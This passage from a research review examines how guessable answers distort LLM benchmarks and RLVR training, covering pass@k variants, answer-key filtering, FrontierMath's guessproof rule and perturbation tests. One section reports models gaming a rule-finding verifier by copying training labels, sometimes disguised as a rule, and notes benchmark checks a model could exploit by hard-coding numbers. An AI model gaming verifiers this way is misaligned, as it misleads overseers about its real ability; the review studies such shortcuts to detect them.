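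Programming offers better evidence, because a random program almost never passes a set of tests. In a range of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model 20, including one that the base model had missed. Greater variety doesn't fully explain the base models' advantage either, because the trained model still fell behind at large k when Yue and colleagues raised its sampling temperature until its outputs were about as random as the base model's. Training on a stronger model's written solutions raised the whole pass@k curve, so the measure can reflect new ability. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) found the same pattern for RLVR in two smaller Qwen2.5 models.

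### Counting only approved reasoning

Wen and colleagues replied that base models catch up on mathematics partly by guessing. Their metric, CoT-Pass@K, uses the same formula as Pass@K but counts a response only if its answer is correct and a judge approves its reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after RLVR on about 17,000 mathematics problems. An 8-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judged each response three times. They reported separate results for responses approved at least once, at least twice, and all three times.

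The base model again caught up under ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead under CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The gap was widest on AIME 2025, whose answers the base model could not have memorised. It was much smaller on MATH-500 and on problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, which the base model could already solve properly with enough attempts. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which has many physics problems and free-form answers.

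Some of the base model's rejected responses were clearly unsound. One problem in Wen and colleagues' preprint concerns rhombuses with corners on a hyperbola and asks for the greatest number below every possible squared length of one diagonal. The model assumed the rhombus was a square and then misplaced a corner. A correct calculation for the square gives 960, but the misplaced corner led to 480, which happens to be the right answer to the problem. On another problem, the model wrote a faulty volume formula, never evaluated it and gave the correct answer, 104.

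The result depends on the judge. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested this judge and two larger ones in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* They took 720 solutions with correct answers from newer Qwen models and damaged them in controlled ways. For example, one edit changed a single number in the middle of the reasoning, and another replaced the correct answer with the same wrong number wherever it appeared. The table shows how often a majority of each judge's verdicts approved the damaged solution.

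| Version of the solution | Wen and colleagues' judge | Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 90% | 98% | 93% |
| One number changed mid-solution | 92% | 98% | 93% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | 87% | 92% | 85% |
| Only the final answer changed | 71% | 34% | 18% |
| Wrong answer used throughout | 62% | 54% | 25% |

None of the judges detected the changed number. The two larger ones mostly checked whether the final answer was right and whether the reasoning agreed with it. The original judge also approved most wrong answers. However, a single altered digit is a mild flaw that a reader might take for a typo, so missing it doesn't prove that the judge would also miss a rhombus treated as a square.

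With a lenient judge, correct guesses still add up over many attempts, but more slowly. If one response in 1,000 guesses the right answer and the judge approves half of those, a model that can't solve the problem still has a 40% chance of passing within 1,024 attempts. With 10% approval, the chance is about 10%. This should help the base model most if it guesses more, so general leniency would make the trained model's lead look smaller rather than producing it.

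The trained model's lead could be false if the judge treated the two models differently. The judge's instructions list missing steps as an error, so it could penalize the base model for short but sound solutions. A long response from the trained model might also look more careful than it is. Wen and colleagues read cases in which the base model had a few correct answers but no approved reasoning, and agreed with the rejections they examined. Wrongful rejection is therefore a less likely explanation, but their check doesn't show whether the trained model's approved responses were sound. Experts could settle this by grading responses from both models without knowing which model wrote them.

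Taşaltı and colleagues also found evidence that correct answers with flawed reasoning accumulate over more attempts. For four Qwen2.5 models, requiring approved reasoning lowered the score by 2.7 points with one attempt and by 19.7 points with 64. The loss was no smaller for the instruction-tuned versions than for the base ones. For newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models, the loss was only 2.0 points with one attempt and 4.1 with 64. The newer models may reason better, or their mistakes may be harder for the judge to detect. The audit can't distinguish between these explanations, because the judges missed errors planted in solutions from two of these newer models. Either way, CoT-Pass@K now provides little information beyond pass@k for models like these.

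### Requiring a minimum success rate

Another way to discount lucky hits is to require a model to succeed often. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie et al., 2025) defines Cover@τ as the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of the model's responses are correct. Suppose model A solves every problem half the time, while model B always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. As k grows, A's pass@k approaches 100% while B's stays at 50%. But Cover@0.8 is zero for A and 50% for B.

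They also proved that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds from 0 to 1:

pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) × Cover@τ dτ

With one attempt, all success-rate thresholds have equal weight, so those below 1% contribute 1% of the total. Their share rises to 15% with 16 attempts, 92% with 256, and nearly 100% with 1,024. With many attempts, the score therefore depends almost entirely on whether a model ever succeeds, rather than on how often.

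Dragoi and colleagues show this on a set of probability problems whose test answers take only 30 different values. The starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solved every problem at least once in 8,192 attempts, but a uniform guesser would almost certainly do so within 256. On a harder version, the starting model beat the trained models at large k, but its coverage dropped sharply at a threshold of just 2.5%. The next table gives averages over five kinds of problem that differed from the training problems. KL-Cov is a training method designed to keep outputs varied.

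| Model | Pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| GRPO | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| KL-Cov | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |

RLVR made these models more reliable, which Yue and colleagues don't dispute. They ask whether a model can ever find a solution, and a high threshold discards rare but genuine solutions as well as guesses. Cover@τ also doesn't check the reasoning. A shortcut that works 60% of the time passes any threshold up to 0.6, and blind guessing on four-option questions, which is right 25% of the time, passes a threshold of 0.2.

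### Which problems a model loses

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, looked for the problems responsible for the reversal, in which training raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k at large k. Zhou argues that GRPO can lose rare solutions before reinforcing them. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight responses contain no correct answer and so provide no training signal. Meanwhile, training on other problems makes the model's outputs less varied, which can eliminate the rare solution.

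In the study, Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B and reports that losses were concentrated on problems the base model solved between about 0.2% and 10% of the time, where pass@256 fell by 39 points. Zhou then tried a safeguard. If none of eight base-model responses to a problem was correct, training left out the usual reward signal for that problem and penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour. Across three runs, average pass@256 on Omni-MATH was 73.0% with the safeguard and 68.3% under ordinary GRPO, compared with 69.1% before training. Pass@1 was also higher with the safeguard, at 29.0% compared with 25.1% under GRPO. If these figures hold, some of the coverage lost in training is avoidable.

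However, Zhou's numbers have unexplained problems. Zhou describes them all as direct measurements from 1,000-step runs, but the first GRPO run's pass@1 and pass@256 scores on Omni-MATH and MATH-500 match, to the decimal, those that Yue and colleagues had published for a 150-step run. The paper also reports about 654 lost problems in the rarely solved group but only about 201 among all problems. These counts can't both be right for the same set of problems. The explanation is plausible, but the size of the effect needs independent confirmation.

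Zhou also checked only final answers. Lucky guesses would appear at success rates between 0.2% and 10%, so some of the lost successes may not have come from sound reasoning. Losing those would lower pass@k without reducing reasoning ability.

Sampling noise can also create apparent gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, while a growing number of others were no longer solved. A stable total can therefore hide real gains. But some new successes may be due to chance, since a model that guesses uniformly among 1,000 possible answers and fails 256 times still has a 23% chance of guessing correctly at least once in the next 256 attempts. Sampling the base model a second time would show how many there are.

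The programming results are the hardest to attribute to guessing, and they conflict. Yue and colleagues found that, with enough attempts, base models caught up with their RLVR-trained counterparts on LiveCodeBench, including one base model that had already learned from a stronger model's solutions. Wen and colleagues also started from such a model, but their RLVR-trained model stayed ahead of it on most versions of the benchmark, even with 1,024 attempts. A second trained model kept its lead over many attempts only on medium and hard problems. RLVR therefore doesn't always narrow the range of problems a model can solve, and the outcome seems to depend on the training recipe and the difficulty of the test.

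The evidence suggests that much of RLVR's gain on a single attempt comes from making existing solutions more likely, and that long training can erase rare ones. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, finding that training changed the distribution of outputs rather than the internal representation of arithmetic errors. But when a base model gets a short-answer mathematics problem right only after many attempts, that is weak evidence that it could already reason its way to the answer. These experiments do not establish either that RLVR never adds solutions or that it reliably does. They also used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the largest systems.

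## What builders of training sets and benchmarks do about guessable answers

Builders of training sets and benchmarks have to decide which questions to keep before research settles how much harm guessing does. Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025) assembled *Big-Math*, a set of 251,122 mathematics questions for reinforcement learning, and excluded the formats they considered easiest to guess. They worried that training would reward flawed reasoning when a guess happened to be right, and they put the chance of guessing a multiple-choice answer correctly at 25% to 50%.

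They started with about 643,000 questions from public collections and had 463,426 left after cleaning each collection separately. Further filters flagged these kinds of question, with some questions counted more than once.

| Kind of question | Number flagged |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 117,018 |
| Several parts | 87,984 |
| Proof | 40,509 |
| Near-duplicate of another question | 27,952 |
| Yes or no | 5,375 |
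| True or false | 949 |

Multiple-choice questions made up a quarter of the set at that stage, and 83% of them came from one collection of Chinese school exams. Proof questions also had to be removed. A proof is practically impossible to guess, but a simple program can't check one written in ordinary language.

Two filters looked for multiple-choice questions. One searched the text for the labels A to D or 1 to 4 in order, after deleting phrases such as "rectangle ABCD". The other used a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, to judge whether the question offered options. Albalak and colleagues read 200 of the model's judgments per round and revised its instructions until it caught more than 98% of multiple-choice questions. In the MATH collection, the text search flagged 1,046 questions and the model flagged 386. Albalak and colleagues say they deliberately made the filtering stricter than necessary,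 so some open-ended questions were removed too.

These filters select questions by format, regardless of how predictable their answers are. One of the paper's sample questions asks for the probability that the middle digit of a random three-digit number is the largest, when the digits are all different. The answer is 1/3, which a model could easily guess. Big-Math also keeps 9,257 problems from MATH, a dataset in which Wang, Basu and colleagues found that more than half of the answers have a short, bounded form. Removing the options eliminates the narrowest answer spaces, but a model's effective answer space can still be small.

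Another filter may even favour questions with guessable answers. Albalak and colleagues wanted to remove questions with wrong answer keys from the largest collections, so they sampled 64 responses per question from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and five to eight from a 405-billion-parameter one. They kept a question only if at least one response matched the key. If a model guesses evenly among ten plausible numbers that include the key's answer, 64 attempts will almost certainly produce a match, whether the key is right or wrong. A model will usually match a long algebraic expression only by solving the problem. Albalak and colleagues acknowledge that the filter probably removed valid problems that were too hard for both models, but they don't discuss guessing here.

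### Rewriting multiple-choice questions

Discarding every multiple-choice question would have cost the dataset many good competition problems, so Albalak and colleagues had the larger Llama model rewrite them in four steps:

1. It identified the mathematical topic, the given facts and the form that the answer should take, and planned how to remove the options.
2. It wrote an open version of the question.
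3. It judged whether the new version still limited the possible answers, changed or omitted any information, or depended on the missing options.
4. It checked that the earlier steps had produced everything they were supposed to.

This left 88,983 questions. The smaller Llama model then attempted each one eight times, and the larger model three times. Albalak and colleagues removed the questions that neither model ever solved and those that the smaller model solved every time, leaving 48,698. After another pass through the general filters, 47,010 remained, about 40% of the multiple-choice questions originally flagged.

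Some multiple-choice questions are easy to convert to open-ended ones. One asked for the sum of the prime factors of 2010 and offered 67, 75, 77, 201 and 210 as options. The new version asks for the sum as a single integer. The answer is still 77 (2 + 3 + 5 + 67), but a blind guess no longer has a one-in-five chance of being right.

Other questions can't be converted to free-answer form this way. One question defined two products and asked whether the first was larger, smaller or equal, or whether this depended on another number. The rewritten version dropped the lettered options but limited the answer to >, < or =, so the third step rejected it as still a multiple-choice question in effect. A question such as "Which of these numbers is prime?" makes no sense without the numbers, and listing them in the text only moves the options. Chandak and colleagues had the same difficulty with benchmarks,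 where more than half of the questions were unsuitable for free answers.

The converted questions are therefore a selection from the originals. Comparisons are harder to include, and questions that are very easy or too hard for the Llama models are missing. The selection also varied by source, with about 71% of the flagged questions from an olympiad collection reaching the final set, compared with 36% of those from the Chinese school exams. If a model learned more from the converted set than from the originals, the choice of questions could be responsible, not just the open format.

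Albalak and colleagues report no such training comparison. They argue from how rewards work that multiple-choice questions are less effective for reinforcement learning. They acted on this view by removing a quarter of their cleaned questions, then using a very large model to recover some of them. The closest test of the practice is by Guo and colleagues, who found that removing the options from medical questions added about a point for Llama and nothing for Qwen.

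### Medical models trained on multiple choice

Some builders of medical models have instead trained on multiple-choice questions. In *Gazal-R1*, Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025) describe a 32-billion-parameter model trained in two stages. They first fine-tuned Qwen3 32B on about 140,000 worked medical examples, then used GRPO on multiple-choice questions only, drawn from a random tenth of a set of about 320,000. They rewarded correct answers, the required format and a preferred length, and penalized repetition. The table shows accuracy before training and after each stage.

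| Test | Qwen3 32B | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, medical questions | 78.4% | 79.3% | 81.6% |
| MedMCQA | 71.6% | 72.3% | 71.9% |
| MedQA | 84.4% | 86.9% | 87.1% |
| PubMedQA | 76.7% | 77.6% | 79.6% |

Reinforcement learning added only about one point on average, a little less than fine-tuning had. Guessable questions evidently didn't ruin the model, but the comparison can't separate their effect from that of the other rewards. All four tests also restrict the possible answers, so they don't show how well the model comes up with a diagnosis itself.

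Adly and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their training data. They write that medical problems often have "simple, guessable answers", especially in multiple-choice form, and that a model can reach the correct letter through illogical or factually wrong reasoning. This is their impression from working with the model, and they don't report how often it happened. The rates they quote come from other studies, some of which only weakly support the claim. In one, ChatGPT-4 scored 92% on diagnostic cases, while doctors who used it improved only from 74% to 76%. Adly and colleagues suggest that the doctors often rejected the model's reasoning. But doctors might also ignore good advice or ask the model the wrong questions, and neither score measures whether the model's reasoning was sound.

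AlphaMed's results are a better reason for concern. The model did well on multiple choice but rarely gave the right short answer when Taveekitworachai and colleagues tested it. Gazal-R1 may not have the same weakness, particularly since it was first trained on worked examples, but its published scores can't rule the weakness out.

### A limit of one per cent

Benchmark builders can design problems from the start so that their answers are hard to guess. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced a set of unpublished problems by professional mathematicians that often take an expert hours or days to solve. Epoch AI, the research institute behind it, requires problems to be "guessproof", with less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer "without the mathematical work". Most answers are therefore large numbers or complicated objects such as matrices, and reviewers look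 for shortcuts.

FrontierMath's limit applies to the best guess available without solving the problem, which makes it stricter than counting the answers that a format allows. On AIME, a model that tries multiples of a number in the question may have far better odds than one in 1,000. Under FrontierMath's limit, the answer should have a min-entropy of at least log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, for someone who hasn't solved the problem.

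Even a 1% chance of guessing correctly can matter when scores are very low. The leading models of 2024 solved less than 2% of the problems, so if every problem had allowed the full 1% chance, guessing could have produced about half of a 2% score. With eight attempts at such a problem, the chance of at least one correct guess would rise to 7.7%. The effect is negligible for a model that solves most of the problems. If it can't solve 12% of them, guessing with a 1% chance on each adds only about 0.12 percentage points to its score.

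A large answer offers less protection against guessing when a model can experiment. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a setup in which a model can run Python code while it works and submits its answer as a small program that may run for up to 30 seconds. The model could calculate a few small cases, guess a formula and use it to produce a huge exact number. Suppose the first terms of a sequence are 1, 2, 4 and 8. If a model guesses that the terms keep doubling and is right, it can give the 30-digit hundredth term without a proof. The guess would be wrong if the sequence counted the regions formed inside a circle by lines joining points on it, because that sequence continues 16, 31.

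The model is told to explain its reasoning before it submits, but the score depends only on the answer. Ren and colleagues were stricter in one of their anti-shortcut prompts, telling the model that trying candidates or extrapolating from small cases without proof would earn "ZERO credit even when the value is correct".

Epoch AI had mathematicians read the reasoning of o3-mini-high, an OpenAI model from early 2025. They rated about 66% of its responses at least three out of five for drawing on relevant mathematical results. The review also called the model a "vibes-based inductive reasoner", which suggests that it tends to infer answers from patterns. Such a model may know a lot of mathematics and still reach an answer without deriving it, and limiting blind guessing doesn't reveal when this happens.

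### Doubts about number-only problems

*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay by a former Olympiad medallist, argues that problems with numerical answers tend to reward calculation and familiar methods, while proofs require more creativity. This is the author's explanation for a gap in o3-mini-high's results. OpenAI reported that the model solved 32% of FrontierMath with a Python tool, but as far as the author knew, it could not solve any recent problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The author had helped choose problems for competitions that required numerical answers and found it surprisingly hard to make creative ones.

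Differences in testing explain at least part of the mismatch. Epoch AI measured only 11% for o3-mini, and its lead mathematician replied that OpenAI had let the model reason for far longer than ordinary users could. The essay's observation about proofs no longer describes what AI can do, since AI systems proved several well-known open results in 2026. Its point about the format is stronger. In the comments, a mathematician who had written problems for FrontierMath said that they "vary greatly in guessability". This contributor had treated resistance to guessing as a critical constraint, while another had said that he did not fully take in the requirement. The 1% limit is therefore better understood as a target for authors and reviewers than as a measured property of each problem.

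Wrong answer keys were a bigger problem than first reported. An early check of a sample found errors in about one problem in 20. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, leaving 338 in the benchmark. If a wrong key is a large, unusual answer, a guess is very unlikely to match it, but a correct solution will be marked wrong. Such errors would have made models look worse than they were, the opposite effect of guessing.

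Models have since come close to solving all of FrontierMath. Arkoudas and Batzoglou report that the best average score was still just under 25% in September 2025. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that, on the corrected version, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the first three tiers and 88% on Tier 4, the hardest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports 98% on Tier 4. Lucky guesses can't explain scores this high. OpenAI's model could have memorized some answers, because OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. But Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's model, scored 88% without that access, so memorization is unlikely to be the main reason for the progress.

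### Answers that a program can test

Epoch AI now runs two further benchmarks under the FrontierMath name, both made up of unsolved problems. The first, Open Problems, asks for a mathematical object or an algorithm that a program can test. Guess-and-test is less of a flaw here, because if a reliable program confirms that an object has the required properties, the object answers the question however the model found it. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says the problems are chosen so that simple brute-force search is hopeless but checking is practical.

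The requirement still favours some kinds of mathematics. A program can confirm a counterexample, but it usually can't confirm that no counterexample exists. For instance, one problem amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, and the same test could not check a proof of the conjecture. Epoch AI acknowledges the bias and says that AI may be especially good at problems of this type. It also estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution the programs could accept.

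Daniel Litt, one of the mathematicians who helped select the problems, writes in the commentary for *About FrontierMath* that when a model breaks a record, people will have to look at the solution to see whether it came from a new idea or only from more computing power. He also warns that some checking programs may test something weaker than the real question, or have a flaw that a model can exploit. Some deliberately accept strong numerical evidence in place of a proof, so a model could pass by finding something that fits the evidence.

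Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, give an example from HorizonMath, another benchmark of open problems. HorizonMath checks whether a formula's value matches a known number to high precision. A model could pass this check by writing the number into its formula or by calculating it numerically, so the benchmark needs a language model to reject such answers.

Their own benchmark avoids this by requiring formal proofs. It has 68 conjectures, nearly all of them posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and a model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. Correctly guessing whether a conjecture is true or false earns nothing without a proof. One problem asks how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7,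 so if the benchmark asked for the number, a random guess among the three would have a one-in-three chance of being right. Adamczewski and Bloom instead turned the problem into three conjectures, one for each number, and each needs its own proof or disproof.

Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and up to 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%), and the other four models solved none. These conjectures were still unsolved, and Bloom had picked them for their difficulty and interest, so the gap between GPT-6 Astra's 3% here and its 98% on Tier 4 doesn't measure the effect of guessing. Requiring proofs in Lean can also lower scores, because a model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, particularly if Lean's library lacks the standard results that the argument uses. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore warn that their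 scores may substantially understate mathematical ability.

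## Tests that change the correct answer

Formal proofs rule out lucky answers, but many useful questions have only a short answer to check. Testers can ask each of these questions several times with different details. In answer perturbation, they change a question so that it has a different correct answer but the same solution method, and they give credit only if the model's answer changes to match.

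The earlier coin question works well for this kind of test. With n tosses, there are 2ⁿ equally likely sequences, and n(n − 1)/2 of them have exactly two heads.

| Tosses | Sequences with exactly two heads | All sequences | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 3/8 |
| 5 | 10 | 32 | 5/16 |
| 7 | 21 | 128 | 21/128 |

A model that has memorised 3/8 passes only the three-toss version. A model that picks the option containing the number of tosses passes the three-toss and five-toss versions, because 3/8 contains a 3 and 5/16 contains a 5. It fails the seven-toss version, because 21/128 contains no 7. A four-toss version wouldn't catch the memorised answer, because the chance is 3/8 again.

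If each version has four options, a model that guesses uniformly gets all three right with probability (1/4)³, or 1 in 64. But if the correct option stays in the same position in all three versions, a model that always answers C passes one set in four. The tester can prevent this by drawing a new position for each version. A model that finds the right option 60% of the time by elimination passes 22% of sets if its successes are independent. If the same shortcut works on either every version of a question or none, the model passes 60% of sets, and more versions of the same kind don't lower that rate, so the choice of changes matters more than the number of versions.

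### Listing labels instead of finding the rule

A shortcut can also succeed when the answer space is practically unlimited. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models facts about trains and asked for a rule that explains which ones travel east. For example, if train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west, a suitable rule is that trains with a red car go east. A correct rule can be written in many ways, so the ordinary verifier has no answer key. It checks that the model's rule picks out all the eastbound trains in the question and no others.

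Some models passed this check by copying the labels from the question (train0 is eastbound, train2 is eastbound, and so on). The question already contains everything the verifier checks, so the guess rate β is close to 1 for a model that lists labels, however many rules are possible. In one case GPT-5 wrote something that looked like a rule but named individual cars instead of a property they shared. Helff and colleagues suspect that training encourages models to hide the trick, though they can't tell with their method whether a model plans it.

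Their test, isomorphic perturbation testing, needs only one answer from the model:

1. The ordinary verifier applies the answer to the original trains.
2. A program gives every train and car a new name, so that train0 becomes t1, for example. Colours and other properties stay the same, and so does each train's direction.
3. The verifier applies the same answer to the renamed trains.
4. An answer that passes the first check and fails the second counts as a shortcut.

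A rule about red cars passes both checks, but a list of old names fails the second. The study used 1,000 tasks in four tiers of difficulty. The table covers some of the 16 models, and a rule counts as found only if it passed both checks.

| Model | Rules found, hardest 250 tasks | Shortcuts, hardest 250 tasks | Shortcuts, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
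| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 0 |

On the hardest tasks, the ordinary verifier would have passed about 77% of GPT-5 nano's answers, although the model found a rule only 3% of the time. Shortcuts were rare on easy tasks. GPT-5 mini took more shortcuts when it had more time to reason.

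Helff and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is specific to models trained with RLVR. None of the eight models they class as trained without it took a shortcut. But two OLMo-3 models trained with RLVR also took none, and GPT-5 nano accounts for nearly three quarters of all the shortcuts. The classification of OpenAI's models is also an assumption. OLMo-3.1, which had more of the same training as OLMo-3, did begin to list labels.

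A training experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on these tasks, one with the ordinary verifier and one with the stricter verifier, which renames the trains. Each run lasted about 500 steps, and they report using 64 H100 processors for about 48 hours. When the model was trained with the ordinary verifier, its rewards under both verifiers rose together until about step 250. The ordinary reward then kept rising while the stricter one levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. When the model was trained with the stricter verifier, the gap stayed near zero.

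Training with the ordinary check therefore led the model to list labels, and training with the stricter check prevented this. The gap doesn't measure skill at finding rules, since a model that learned nothing would also have a gap of zero. The experiment covers only one kind of task and one small model.

### New numbers in old problems

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) made changing numbers a well-known way to test mathematical reasoning. It turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers. Later studies applied the idea to competition problems. *VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025) turned most of the problems in three contests into templates and tested models on up to five versions of each. In one template, the task is to count the complex numbers z that satisfy zⁿ = z̄, where z̄ is the conjugate of z. The answer is n + 2, so it changes with the exponent.

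The strict score counts a problem as solved only if the model solves every version of it, while the loose score is the average over versions. The two scores differ greatly on AIME 2024.

| Model | Original problems | Loose score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oat-Zero-7B | 34.0% | 22.3% | 12.8% |
| Light-R1-7B-DS | 40.8% | 40.6% | 23.8% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 51.7% | 50.9% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 86.8% | 82.3% | 73.7% |
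| o4-mini-high | 91.8% | 89.0% | 78.1% |

The paper's headline figure for AIME 2024 is a 58.8% relative decline, averaged over the models with 7 billion parameters, but the decline is only about 16% with the loose score. Most of the larger decline comes from requiring a model to solve every version of a problem. A model that solves each version 80% of the time, independently, solves all five only 33% of the time, even if it has never seen the original. The loose score is therefore a fairer test of recall. On the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's loose score was 22.7%, compared with 36.9% on the original problems. This drop fits the memorisation that Wu and colleagues found in that model.

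Some of the templates are poor tests of recall. In one, a frog makes random jumps along a number line, and the task is to find the chance that it lands on a given number. The chance is always 1/2, so a memorised answer is correct in every version.

Another template shows how ambiguous wording can lower a score in a way that looks like lost recall. In the original problem, a player picks four numbers from the set {1, 2, 3, …, 9, 10}, and the answer is 116. The template replaces only the 10. If the new value is 15, the set becomes {1, 2, 3, …, 9, 15}, which, read literally, still has ten members, so 116 is the correct answer. But the answer key has 376, which is correct for a set of 15 numbers. A model that answered 116 after reading the question literally would be marked wrong and would seem to be repeating a memorised answer.

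### Lost recall or harder problems

Changing a problem's numbers can also make it harder. To separate this effect from a failure to recall the answer, *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same procedure to benchmarks that differ in difficulty and in how widely their problems have circulated. GPT-5 turned each problem into a template, along with one program that chooses new values and another that computes the answer. The second program had to reproduce the original answer. The conversion cost about $100 for all 1,319 GSM8K problems and about $11 for each AIME problem. Sixteen models then answered every question five times.

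| Benchmark | Original problems | New versions | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: easy, widely circulated | 94.9% | 95.2% | +0.4 |
| Beyond-AIME: hard, less circulated | 58.3% | 57.3% | −1.0 |
| AIME 2025: hard, widely circulated | 79.2% | 72.1% | −7.1 |
| AIME 2024: hard, in circulation for longer | 84.5% | 70.3% | −14.2 |

If new numbers generally made hard problems harder, Beyond-AIME scores should have fallen too. The changes were about the same size in both AIME years, so their size doesn't explain why scores fell further on AIME 2024. Scores on AIME 2024 again fell about twice as far as those on AIME 2025 when Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the versions. Ambiguous questions are also an unlikely cause, since experts solved and accepted all 220 AIME and Beyond-AIME questions. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the fall reflects familiarity with particular problems.

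This is the best available evidence for lost recall, but each AIME year has only 30 problems. The reported margin of error for AIME 2024, about three points either way, covers only variation between models, not between problems. All 16 models scored lower on AIME 2024, but they all answered the same questions, so a few unusually hard new versions could have lowered every score.

The paper describes two failures that appear to have different causes. DeepSeek V3.2 solved a problem about placing chips on a 5 × 5 grid, then treated a 1 × 2 grid as if it were 2 × 2. The new problem is much smaller, so harder calculation can't explain the error. Gemini 3 Pro solved a problem about colouring the corners of an octagon but failed with a 12-sided polygon. It correctly handled up to four corners of one colour, which was enough for the octagon, but went wrong at five. Cheng and colleagues think it applied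 the old solution where it no longer worked, but the new problem also requires more work.

One of their templates comes from the triangle problem whose circumscribed circle has radius R = 13. The requested product is always 6 × R × r, where r is the radius of the inscribed circle. With R = 13 and r = 6, the answer is 468, and with R = 14 and r = 5, it is 420. A model that repeats a memorised 468 gets the new version wrong, but a model can still benefit from the preference for multiples of R described earlier, or pass by remembering the formula without deriving it.

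The evidence for GSM8K conflicts. Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, kept the new numbers small so that the arithmetic would stay easy. Accuracy still fell by 12 to 26 points on GSM8K, though it mostly stayed near or above 98% on two sets of simpler problems. Barker and colleagues tested three models that were not in Cheng and colleagues' study. They also started only with problems that a model had already solved, so any it had solved by luck could only lower its score. Faulty new questions may also have contributed to the drop, because the procedure relied mainly on automatic checks. Letting the models use a calculator would help identify the cause, since it would remove arithmetic slips but not errors of method.

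### When "none of the others" is correct

Changing the numbers is of little use for questions about history or law. In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) instead replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", making that the correct answer. They tested models on MMLU and on a university entrance exam that had never been published. The table gives accuracy on the English versions.

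| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, replaced | Private exam, original | Private exam, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 60% | 54% |
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 92% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 85% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 87% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 72% | 14% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 57% of its original value on MMLU and by 50% on the private exam. Sánchez Salido and colleagues attribute these losses largely to memorisation, but if the models had mainly lost the help of memorised test questions, accuracy should have fallen much less on the private exam.

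GPT-3.5 Turbo's score of 9% suggests another cause. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the model must have been biased against the new option, which Sánchez Salido and colleagues note is seldom correct in ordinary tests. The replacement also changes the task, because a model has to reject all the other options instead of picking the best one.

Replacing the correct option with "none of the above" is fair only if the other options are definitely wrong. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) describes the replacement as suitable for questions with precise answers, such as the chemical symbol for gold. Medical questions often ask for the best next step, and when the best option is removed, the second best may be a reasonable answer. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a clinician reviewed 100 altered MedQA questions,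 and the test used only 68 of them. All six models did worse on the altered versions of those 68 questions than on the originals, even with instructions to reason step by step. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 80.9% to 42.6%.

Neither test would work as a training set, because the correct answer is always "none of the others" and a model could earn full reward by choosing it every time. Using the phrase as a wrong option in some questions would prevent this, and would also help show how much of the fall in scores comes from models avoiding the phrase.

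### Shuffling the options

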